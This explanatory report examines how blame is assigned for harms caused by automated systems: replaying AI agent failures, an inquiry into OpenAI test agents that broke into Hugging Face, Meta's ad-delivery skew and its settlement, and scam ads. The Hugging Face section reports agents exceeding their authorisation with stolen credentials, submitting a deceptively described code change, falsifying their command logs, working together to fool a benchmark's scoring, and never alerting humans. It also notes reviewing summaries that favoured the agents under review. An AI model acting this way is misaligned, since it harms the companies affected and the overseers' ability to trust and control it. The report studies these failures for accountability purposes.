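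It is easy to miss a failure in a small test. Ten runs of the old model with the new instructions will produce no refunds more than half the time, which may lead somebody to declare the old model safe. A single replay of the exact combination that did the damage will go smoothly 69% of the time, so a company that says it "could not reproduce" a failure should also say how many times it tried. Rare failures are even harder to detect. One that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs still has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 10,000 replays.

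An investigator can avoid many runs by starting the replay just before the error, with the earlier steps copied from the log. But the replacement model then starts from a situation that another model created, and it may carry on in the same direction. The result shows only whether the replacement would have made the same move from that point. The investigator has to replay the task from the beginning to learn whether it would have reached that point at all.

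Keeping the outside world the same between runs is also hard. The investigator can replay recorded responses from a website or database until the replacement does something the original never did, and after that needs a simulation. A party that dislikes the result can challenge the simulation. If the original run involved another company's agent, the investigator may be unable to obtain that agent.

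### Programs that look for the error

Someone has to choose which steps of a long log to replay, and researchers have tried to automate that choice. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models then searched for both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving the stretch that could contain the error. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

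Those scores are out of date. Within months, West and colleagues, in *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), had a model work out what would have happened if a given step had gone differently. They reported that this method found the right step in 47.5% of the logs from automatically assembled systems and 29.3% of those from hand-built ones. The models in both papers are also well behind those of late 2026.

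Who&When is designed to identify one agent and one step, a limit that better models will not remove. In the hotel case, changing either the model or the instructions would have prevented most of the refunds. A rule that picks the earlier of two such errors lets annotators agree on an answer, but the order of the errors is a poor guide to how much each mattered.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (May 2026) reports experiments on a related task, spotting a failing run before it ends. The experiments used logs from four sets of test tasks, covering work such as web navigation and command-line jobs. Software converted the logs into a common sequence of steps and grouped the steps into typical events. Monitors trained on these events then estimated from the first part of a run whether it would fail. Some monitors were neural networks, and others were finite-state machines,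 which move through a limited number of labelled states, so a person can see what set off a warning.

The paper scored the monitors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about the proportion of failing cases. All the trained monitors did much better than guessing, and the paper reports that its approach also did much better than a language model with no training for the task. On the web tasks, an early return to the homepage, which happened on average a quarter of the way through the run, carried a failure risk of 0.857. The risk was 0.518 for a loop of repeated clicks and only 0.038 for a search that fitted the task.

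The paper uses these predictions to infer who was at fault. It takes one warning state, a badly aimed search, as a sign that a skill developer failed to set limits on retrieval (a skill is an add-on that gives an agent an ability). It takes another, a detour to an outside search engine, as a sign that a platform operator failed to restrict navigation. But a state can predict failure without causing it. An agent may well return to the homepage because it is already lost, for example. To show that the skill was at fault, somebody would have to change it and see whether failures became rarer, and the reported results do not include such a test. Investigators can still use the monitors to pick a few dozen suspicious moments out of thousands of runs, and then test those moments with replays.

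The Hugging Face inquiry shows how 2026 models perform when the logs are real and incomplete. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so Wijk and colleagues handed much of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while making an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The researchers think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the inquiry would have been impossible in six days without the agents.

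The researchers also worried about bias. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no outright lies in the summaries, but they are not confident that they would have caught any. Having another developer's model review the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

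### What the investigators settled about the agents' motives

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI system must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked that way, which they did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found the message board and began to work together.

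Hugging Face's statement, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), described the intrusion as an attempt to obtain answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote that the scoring program would examine their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

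The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI classifier tagged every reason it found in each agent's written reasoning.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
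| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the classifier had to choose one main reason, it chose the scoring program for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers had no time to check the tags carefully, and they warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want another's records in order to copy an answer or to see how it had been scored. The finding that the scoring program mattered to nearly every agent looks solid, but the claim that it mattered more than solutions is less well supported.

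The reliability of an agent's account of its actions depends partly on when the agent gave it. The PocketOS agent explained itself only after the deletion, when a model can produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. The Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning before they acted. They also tried hard to falsify the record of their commands but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone logged it. Their reasoning is therefore better evidence than an explanation given afterward, although it can still leave out what actually drove a choice.

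Some of that reasoning is relevant to fault. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but very few held back. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. So it would be hard to argue that the agents had simply misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

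### What they could not settle

The researchers could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is an understandable precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it rules out the most informative experiment. That experiment would run each of the two models on two sets of tasks, one with the impossible tasks and one without, crossing them in the same way as the hotel's model and instructions.

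Wijk and colleagues convincingly explain how impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but they can't yet say how many agents would have attacked anyway. We also can't conclude from the 95% figure that the internal model was more inclined to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started and how much time each had to work.

The agreed scope also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into its own systems after July 13. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the inquiry about what the agents did, but little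 about which of OpenAI's decisions made them likely to do it.

LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to these limits, and some refused to call the inquiry independent because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The researchers took no payment, and they disclose that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice. The first set of about 285 transcripts omitted most of the agents involved. It came from a search for signs of the intrusion itself, which would tend to miss agents that had only used the message board. After the researchers pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search.

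METR had called for more than this in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders. One of METR's central questions is how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment, which the August inquiry had to leave out.

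### The choices that California blames

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the company's decisions. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state mainly alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, without proper oversight; that during testing it left out or removed protections that its public products have; and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed 27.

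The outside inquiry supports some of these allegations better than others. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol because the test was about hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. The warning signs are also documented. An agent gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, and the outage followed on July 4.

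The word "ignored" is harder to support, because OpenAI paused some of its tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access and replaced the store before it approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, agents were leaving each other messages in the new store, which, as the researchers understand it, was not designed to keep its users apart. A fairer criticism may be that OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found but left the agents a way to communicate.

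The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI built the models, configured the agents, set their tasks and ran the environment they escaped from, so the state doesn't have to trace an instruction from one company to another, as Srinivasan's claimant would. The impossible tasks came from ExploitGym, but OpenAI chose that benchmark and decided how many agents to run on it at once.

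*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to its technical report, the independent report and stronger safeguards. The state replies, in effect, that published reports are no substitute for records. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over evidence, the state could ask for what the August inquiry lacked, including the transcripts from after July 13 and the training history of the internal model. It could also ask for supervised access to the model, which OpenAI says it encrypted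 and has not said it deleted.

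## Separating platform, advertiser and rival bidders when ads reach a skewed audience

In the Hugging Face case, investigators could look for most of the causes inside one company, but far more companies affect the result of an advertising auction. Who sees a job ad depends on the employer that placed it, the platform's software and every other advertiser competing for the same people's attention. Outsiders can't inspect individual auctions, so researchers have studied them mostly by buying ads and recording who sees the ads.

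Delivery skew is a difference between the people an advertiser aimed an ad at and the people who saw it. For example, an employer might aim a job ad at every adult in a city and find that most of the viewers were men. This matters more for a job ad than for a razor ad, because people can't apply for a job they never hear about, and US law restricts discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit.

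### How Meta's auction chooses an ad

Meta holds an auction each time it has a space to fill on somebody's Facebook or Instagram feed. Every ad whose audience includes that person can compete. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

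The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a given user is to take that action, and the quality score rates the ad's text and images.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click and Meta estimates a 4% chance that a certain woman will click. The bid is worth 4 cents each time the ad appears, and a quality score worth 1 cent brings the total to 5 cents. A shop bids $1.40 per click, and Meta estimates a 5% chance that she will click on its ad. With the same quality score, the shop's total is 8 cents, so Meta shows her the shop's ad.

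| Term | What the advertiser decides | What Meta decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser bid | The budget, and sometimes a cap on bids | Usually the actual bid for each person |
| Estimated action rate | The ad's content, and which action to aim for | The prediction for each person |
| Ad quality score | The ad's content | The score |

The name "advertiser bid" is a little misleading, because most advertisers give Meta a budget and Meta's software bids for them. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta doesn't tell advertisers what it bid for each person or what it cost to reach that person. Rival advertisers aren't in the formula for the employer's ad, but they determine the total that ad has to beat.

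### Targeting, predictions and rivals

The simplest source of skew is the advertiser's own targeting. In 2016, ProPublica journalists were able to run housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded people by "ethnic affinity", as Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues recount in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). Meta has since removed many of these targeting options. Under its *Special Ad Categories* rules, last updated in May 2026, US advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products can't target by gender, age range or postal code, and any area they target around a city or address must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

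Other advertisers have more control, and since October 2026 Meta has also let them pair each image or video in a campaign with the age range and gender it suits best, provided the campaign's overall audience stays broad. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*, pointed out that Meta had not explained how its delivery system would treat these pairings. If a retailer marks a picture of a sweater as suited to women and 90% of its viewers are women, it will be hard to tell how much of the skew came from the retailer's choice and how much from predictions Meta would have made anyway.

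Meta's predictions can skew delivery even when the advertiser targets everyone. Suppose Meta estimates that men have a 4% chance of clicking on the employer's ad and women 2%. If the employer bids $1 per click and the ad's quality adds 1 cent, the ad is worth 5 cents in the auction for a man and 3 cents for a woman. A rival ad worth 4 cents for everyone will win the auctions for women, so only men will see the job ad. This can happen even if Meta's predictions are accurate and the auction works as designed.

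If no rival bid between 3 and 5 cents, though, the lower estimate would make no difference. The platform's prediction and the rival's bid together produce this skew, so its size can change from day to day even when Meta's software stays the same.

Rival bidders can also cause skew when Meta predicts no difference between the sexes. Suppose an employer bids 5 cents for a single showing of a job ad to each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, shops bid 8 cents for 500 of the same women, and everything else in the formula is equal. The shops win those 500 women. The job ad reaches the other 500 women and all 1,000 men, so two-thirds of its audience is male, though nobody chose to exclude women. The employer wanted to reach everyone, and the shops were looking for customers and may never have known that the job ad existed. This effect is called competitive spillover, because demand for one group's attention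 in one market changes who sees ads in another.

The job ad would have reached every woman if the shops had bid less, if the employer had bid more than 8 cents for the contested women, or if Meta had corrected for the difference. But Meta's rules for job ads forbid the employer to select women or to use bid multipliers, which let an advertiser bid more for some people than for others. These rules stop employers from favouring men, but they also leave Meta as the only party able to make a targeted correction when an ad skews towards men. The employer could still raise its bid for everyone, but it would then overpay for 1,500 people it was already reaching.

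### Paired ads

Researchers can't tell from a skewed audience alone which of these causes produced it, so they use a paired-ads audit. They buy two ads that differ only in content and run them at the same time, with the same budget, objective and target audience. Both ads then face the same rival bidders and the same people online. If one ad reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, neither targeting nor the general price of women's attention can explain the gap, which leaves the content and how the platform's software responds to it.

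The method can't measure competitive spillover because it removes that effect from the comparison. If the employer in the example ran two equally appealing job ads, both might reach twice as many men as women. The audit would find no difference between the ads and might wrongly suggest that delivery was fair. To detect the effect of rivals, a researcher has to keep the content the same and vary something that affects how well the ad competes, such as its budget.

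Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker provided early evidence in *Algorithmic bias?* (2019) that rival bidders can skew an ad's audience. They studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, which they explained by advertisers competing hard for younger women and making it more expensive to reach them. A system that buys the cheapest views will then show the ad mostly to men, even if it isn't designed to favor men for science careers.

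Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to test rivals' influence separately from the platform's. When they targeted identical ads at the same audience with different budgets, the share of men among viewers fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. That fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, since an advertiser with little money loses the expensive auctions first. An employer that spends little on advertising can therefore reach a more male audience without knowing it.

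Content had much larger effects. With identical targeting, ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and ads about cosmetics one that was over 90% female. The researchers then ran ads for real jobs and homes. These are their most extreme results for jobs:

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% male and 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
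| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Some housing ads reached audiences that were over 72% Black, while others with the same targeting and budget reached audiences that were just over 51% Black. The researchers warned against generalizing from their own ads to how Facebook delivered job or housing ads overall.

Facebook's automated classification of ad images can skew who sees an ad before any viewer reacts to it. Ali and colleagues showed this by making stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. The ads still went to measurably different audiences. This skew therefore can't be explained by the software learning from viewers' responses to the ad, as it might if men clicked on lumber jobs and women didn't. The software presumably learned its associations from earlier users' behaviour, so users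 still contributed to the skew, but Facebook chose to act on a prediction about a group before it had evidence of how people responded to the ad.

Differences in qualifications could also explain why some job ads reach more men. To control for this, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann in 2021 paired ads for jobs that required the same qualifications at companies whose workforces had different gender balances. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, where women were more common. On Facebook, the ad from the company with more men in its workforce reached a larger share of men. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. The two platforms have different users and advertisers, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is evidence against the idea that any system for matching ads to people must produce this skew.

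In 2024, the same three researchers paired for-profit college ads with public university ads and found racial differences in how Meta delivered them. Imana and colleagues write that in the earlier audits, both ads in a pair ran at the same time and targeted exactly the same audience, which made it possible to see which ad the software showed more often to which people.

These studies describe the system as it was when the researchers tested it. Meta has since changed how it delivers housing ads and, to a lesser degree, job and credit ads, so the 2019 percentages can't serve as estimates of current skew in those categories.

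### What the 2022 settlement required

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019. According to Ali and colleagues, Facebook responded that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Their study provided such evidence soon afterwards. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta in June 2022. Justice Department officials described two claims when they announced the case. The disparate treatment claim was that Meta intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them. The disparate impact claim was that the algorithms affected groups differently, whatever Meta intended.

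No court decided either claim, because the parties settled on the day the government sued. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied all wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054. That was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Meta also dropped a tool that built audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, or VRS.

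VRS compares two groups. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and people who saw more ads count for more. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw the housing ad. For gender, the variance is

½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|).

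In the invented job ad, if the 1,000 women and 1,000 men normally see equal numbers of ads, each group's eligible share is 50%. Women received a third of the ad's showings and men two-thirds, so the variance is ½ × (16.7% + 16.7%) = 16.7%. This is the proportion of showings that would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience.

When the variance is too high, VRS uses a multiplier to raise the bid for people likely to be in a group that has seen too little of the ad, or to lower it for people likely to be in one that has seen too much. The component that makes this choice uses a numerical summary of each viewer and the latest measurement for the ad as a whole, and doesn't receive anyone's gender or race directly. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes.

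The settlement avoids having to determine how much skew comes from Meta's predictions and how much from rival bidders. The variance includes both, and Meta has to reduce the total. Meta is in effect responsible for correcting the effects of other companies' bids, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since only Meta could do it. The variance excludes skew from the advertiser's targeting because it is measured against the audience the advertiser targeted. The settlement addressed that skew separately by keeping the limits on targeting.

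In January 2023 the parties agreed on how many housing ads had to meet each limit.

| Size of ad | Gender variance within 5% | Gender variance within 10% | Race variance within 5% | Race variance within 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1,000 showings | 84.5% | 91.7% | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| At least 300 showings | 78.3% | 90.2% | 56.8% | 80.1% |

Imana and colleagues found several weaknesses in these targets. The targets count showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender. They also give every ad above the minimum the same weight, whatever its size. The targets allow 19% of ads to miss the 10% race limit, and in the researchers' sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. The researchers had no evidence that Meta had exempted its largest ads, and political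 advertising may differ from housing, but the published targets couldn't have shown whether it had.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the government approved, checked the results every four months. It could recalculate the variance from the aggregate figures Meta supplied, but it ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it had little way to check the figures themselves.

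### What happened to delivery and to cost

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from the outside by running the same ad twice, once with the system and once without. They turned it on by declaring an ad to be about housing. Real housing ads must carry that label and so can't be run without VRS, so the researchers used six other ads, including ads for a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and gender, and ran 36 pairs of ads, 18 to measure delivery by gender and 18 to measure delivery by race.

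VRS greatly reduced the variance for race, from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for gender, where the variance was already under 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

To keep two identical ads from bidding against each other, the researchers showed the two versions to different people. The versions could therefore face different rival bidders, whereas earlier paired audits had held rivals constant. This probably adds noise to the figures more than it favours one version, because the researchers drew the audiences at random and repeated each test three times.

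The baseline is a bigger problem because only Meta knows the true eligible shares. The researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with VRS. Those ads will lie close to their own average, so VRS may look somewhat better than it is. But the change in delivery doesn't depend on that estimate. Without VRS, the audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% Black, and with the housing label it was 43–44% Black.

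The researchers also used the same ad to check Meta's voluntary promises. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result with no correction. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker standard where no court was enforcing one.

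On average, VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

### Who paid for the correction

The invented job ad shows why a correction can cost money and how different people can end up paying for it. In this example, an advertiser pays what it bids, and 9 cents is enough to outbid the shops.

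| Approach | Women reached | Men reached | Total cost | Cost per person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bid 5 cents for everyone | 500 | 1,000 | $75.00 | 5.0 cents |
| Stop showing the ad to men after 500 | 500 | 500 | $50.00 | 5.0 cents |
| Outbid the shops for some women, on the original budget | 678 | 678 | $74.92 | 5.5 cents |
| Outbid the shops for all the women | 1,000 | 1,000 | $120.00 | 6.0 cents |

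The last three approaches all reduce the variance to zero, so a regulator that looks only at the variance can't tell their outcomes apart. Stopping at 500 men saves the employer money, but 500 men lose the chance to see the job and no woman gains it. Outbidding the shops on the original budget gives 178 more women that chance but takes it from 322 men. Reaching everyone costs the employer another $45.

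Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passed the cost of VRS on to advertisers. Their figures fit this. Each ad had a $20 budget. If Meta spent all of it, a 9.82% fall in reach implies a rise of about 10.9% in the cost per person reached, close to the average rise they measured. Meta would have collected $20 either way. The people who no longer saw the ads missed opportunities. Meta bore the penalty, the reviewer's fees and the cost of building the system. Nobody outside the company knows whether VRS changed its total revenue, because that depends on which ads filled the spaces that housing ads gave up.

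Some extra cost may be unavoidable when rivals value one group more. But when the researchers split a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. This shows that at least part of the added cost came from the way Meta built VRS. The researchers don't offer the split as a finished solution, because equal budgets may not buy equal numbers of showings. The targeting rules forbid choosing an audience by gender, so a landlord couldn't copy the method, but Meta could do it on the landlord's behalf, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS.

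Imana and colleagues also suggest that Meta could change how it prices these ads and absorb some of the cost. The settlement let Meta choose the method, but Meta did not pay for that method's inefficiency.

### After court oversight ended

The settlement and the court's power to enforce it lasted four years from the court's approval on June 27, 2022. The parties could have jointly asked to change the terms, but no extension appears to have been announced. Meta's duty under the agreement to run VRS and report on it therefore seems to have lapsed on June 27, 2026. Meta doesn't appear to have announced whether it still uses the system.

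The targeting rules that Meta updated a month earlier cover what advertisers may choose, whereas VRS corrected how ads were delivered afterwards. The rules don't settle the question, because an advertiser could follow all of them and still reach a skewed audience, as Ali and colleagues demonstrated.

The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government gave up the claims it had when the settlement began and promised not to sue over the same matters while the settlement lasted. The government now appears free to bring a case about more recent ad delivery, though it may not want to. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes the federal government as pulling back from civil rights enforcement.

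Anyone with an advertising account could repeat these tests without waiting for a lawsuit. The comparison in which the hair-product ad's audience went from 60–65% to 43–44% Black used three pairs of ads, which would cost $120 at the researchers' budget. All 36 pairs would cost $1,440, and the audiences would also have to be built. If the housing label no longer changed the audience, Meta would probably have turned off or weakened VRS.

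### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

VRS never covered education, which isn't one of Meta's special ad categories. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court over the kind of pattern the 2024 audit had found. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta racially discriminates in access to higher education by disproportionately steering ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public and non-profit colleges to white users.

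The case relies on the District's human rights and consumer protection laws, so it doesn't depend on federal enforcement. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss it on July 24, 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Brody, the court regarded the alleged conduct as "archetypal" discrimination. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. No trial, settlement or ruling on the facts appears to have followed.

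The Equal Rights Center sued only Meta, not the colleges or the other advertisers in the auction. A paired audit suits that claim because it holds the colleges' targeting and the rivals' bids constant. Meta could still argue that its software responded to real differences in what people clicked on. The transparent-image experiment is one answer, but Ali and colleagues ran it years ago and did not test college ads. Meta could produce better evidence by rerunning past auctions with the predicted difference between Black and white users removed and rivals' bids unchanged, then counting how many people would have seen a different college's ad.

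## Establishing what a platform knew and contributed: scam advertisements

The job and college ads in the delivery-skew studies were mostly honest, and the dispute was about who saw them. A scam ad is part of a fraud, so the scammer is clearly most to blame. But scammers often work from abroad under false names, and victims who can't reach them have sued Meta instead. To decide those claims, a court has to establish what Meta knew and what it contributed to the fraud.

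### From the scammer to the victim's money

A scheme in January 2025 used shares in China Liberal Education Holdings (CLEU), a penny stock. Investors who lost money brought a proposed class action, Bouck v. Meta Platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) summarises their allegations. An ad from an account called "AI Investment" appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, promoting a trading group with returns of 30 to 40 percent a day. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy CLEU.

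The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days while the scammers' partners were selling from a secret holding of 240 million shares. The holding became public on January 30, and the price fell to 15 cents. The investors said they lost more than $300 million.

| Step | The scammers | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| The lie | Invented the endorsement | No part |
| Wording and images | Supplied the starting material | Its AI allegedly produced further versions |
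| Fraud check | Submitted the ad | Estimated the odds of fraud and reviewed the ad |
| Auction | Paid for the campaign | Ranked the ad against its rivals and showed it |
| Personalisation | No part | Tended to show more scam ads to people who clicked on one |
| WhatsApp group | Posed as advisers | Carried the encrypted messages |
| Payment | Sold their shares to the victims | No part, but it had already earned money from the ad |

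The lie and the platform's display of the ad are both but-for causes of the loss, because nobody would have joined the groups if either had been missing. The AI versions of the ad may not be, because the scammers might have done nearly as well with the original. The lack of a stricter fraud check is an omission that matters only if such a check would have stopped the ad.

The entries on fraud scoring and personalisation come from documents about Meta's general practice. If the account that ran the CLEU ads had a fraud score, nobody has published it.

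### What Meta's documents show

Reuters reviewed a cache of Meta's internal documents and reported on them in November and December 2025. The stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone answered most of the main points.

| Finding from the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud | Reuters quotes no reply on the threshold itself. Stone said in general that the documents "present a selective view" |
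| Below that threshold, likely scammers had to pay more to win an auction ("penalty bids") | The aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly |
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate ads. The true figure was lower, but Stone declined to give it |
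| In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |

An advertiser that Meta's software rated 90% likely to be a fraudster could therefore keep advertising. If such ratings are accurate, 10 of every 100 advertisers with that score are honest. If a ban were the only remedy, a 95% threshold would make sense for someone who thinks banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudster (0.95/0.05 = 19). Meta could also use penalty bids, so it may have weighed the two errors less unequally than that. But banning an honest advertiser costs Meta and its customer money, while keeping a fraudster mostly harms the people who see the ad.

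The 10.1% estimate covered illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as scams. A narrower figure in the documents is $7 billion a year from scam ads with clear signs of fraud, or about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

The 0.15% figure is about $135 million for the half-year. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the limit allowed the team to give up less than 4% of that income. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Stone's reply would matter a good deal if staff had been free to exceed the figure, but the manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails", which suggests the figure was a limit rather than a forecast.

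These figures show how much money was at stake, but not how far Meta's conduct affected the amount of fraud. Its handling of Chinese advertisers provides better evidence of that. In the second half of 2024, a special Meta team cut ads for scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's revenue from Chinese advertisers. Meta then disbanded the team and for a time lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

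Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Neither point contradicts the percentages. The rate halved when Meta enforced its rules harder and rose again when it stopped doing so, which is good evidence that enforcement made a difference, although this was not a controlled experiment and scammers' activity also changes from month to month.

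Taiwan provides a second comparison. When Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify advertisers' identities, Meta's tests found an immediate drop in scam ads of up to 29%. But Meta's software then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, so counting only Taiwanese victims would overstate how much harm the change prevented.

Verifying advertisers in every country would avoid that problem and is a plausible baseline for what a careful platform could have done. Reuters reported that Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. Meta estimated the worldwide cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Google had already verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta planned to announce verification for all advertisers, then cancelled the plan. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet", which is true but doesn't explain the cancellation.

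### How a penalty bid works

Meta has not published the formula for penalty bids, and its auction also depends on predicted clicks and ad quality. In a simplified, hypothetical auction, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. A suspected scammer bids $10, but the platform penalizes the bid by counting it at 60% of its value, so it competes as a $6 bid.

| Honest advertiser's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Change in platform's revenue |
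|---:|---|---|---:|
| $5 | Scammer wins and pays $5 | Scammer wins and pays $8.33 | +$3.33 |
| $7 | Scammer wins and pays $7 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $6 | −$1 |
| $12 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $10 | Honest advertiser wins and pays $6 | −$4 |

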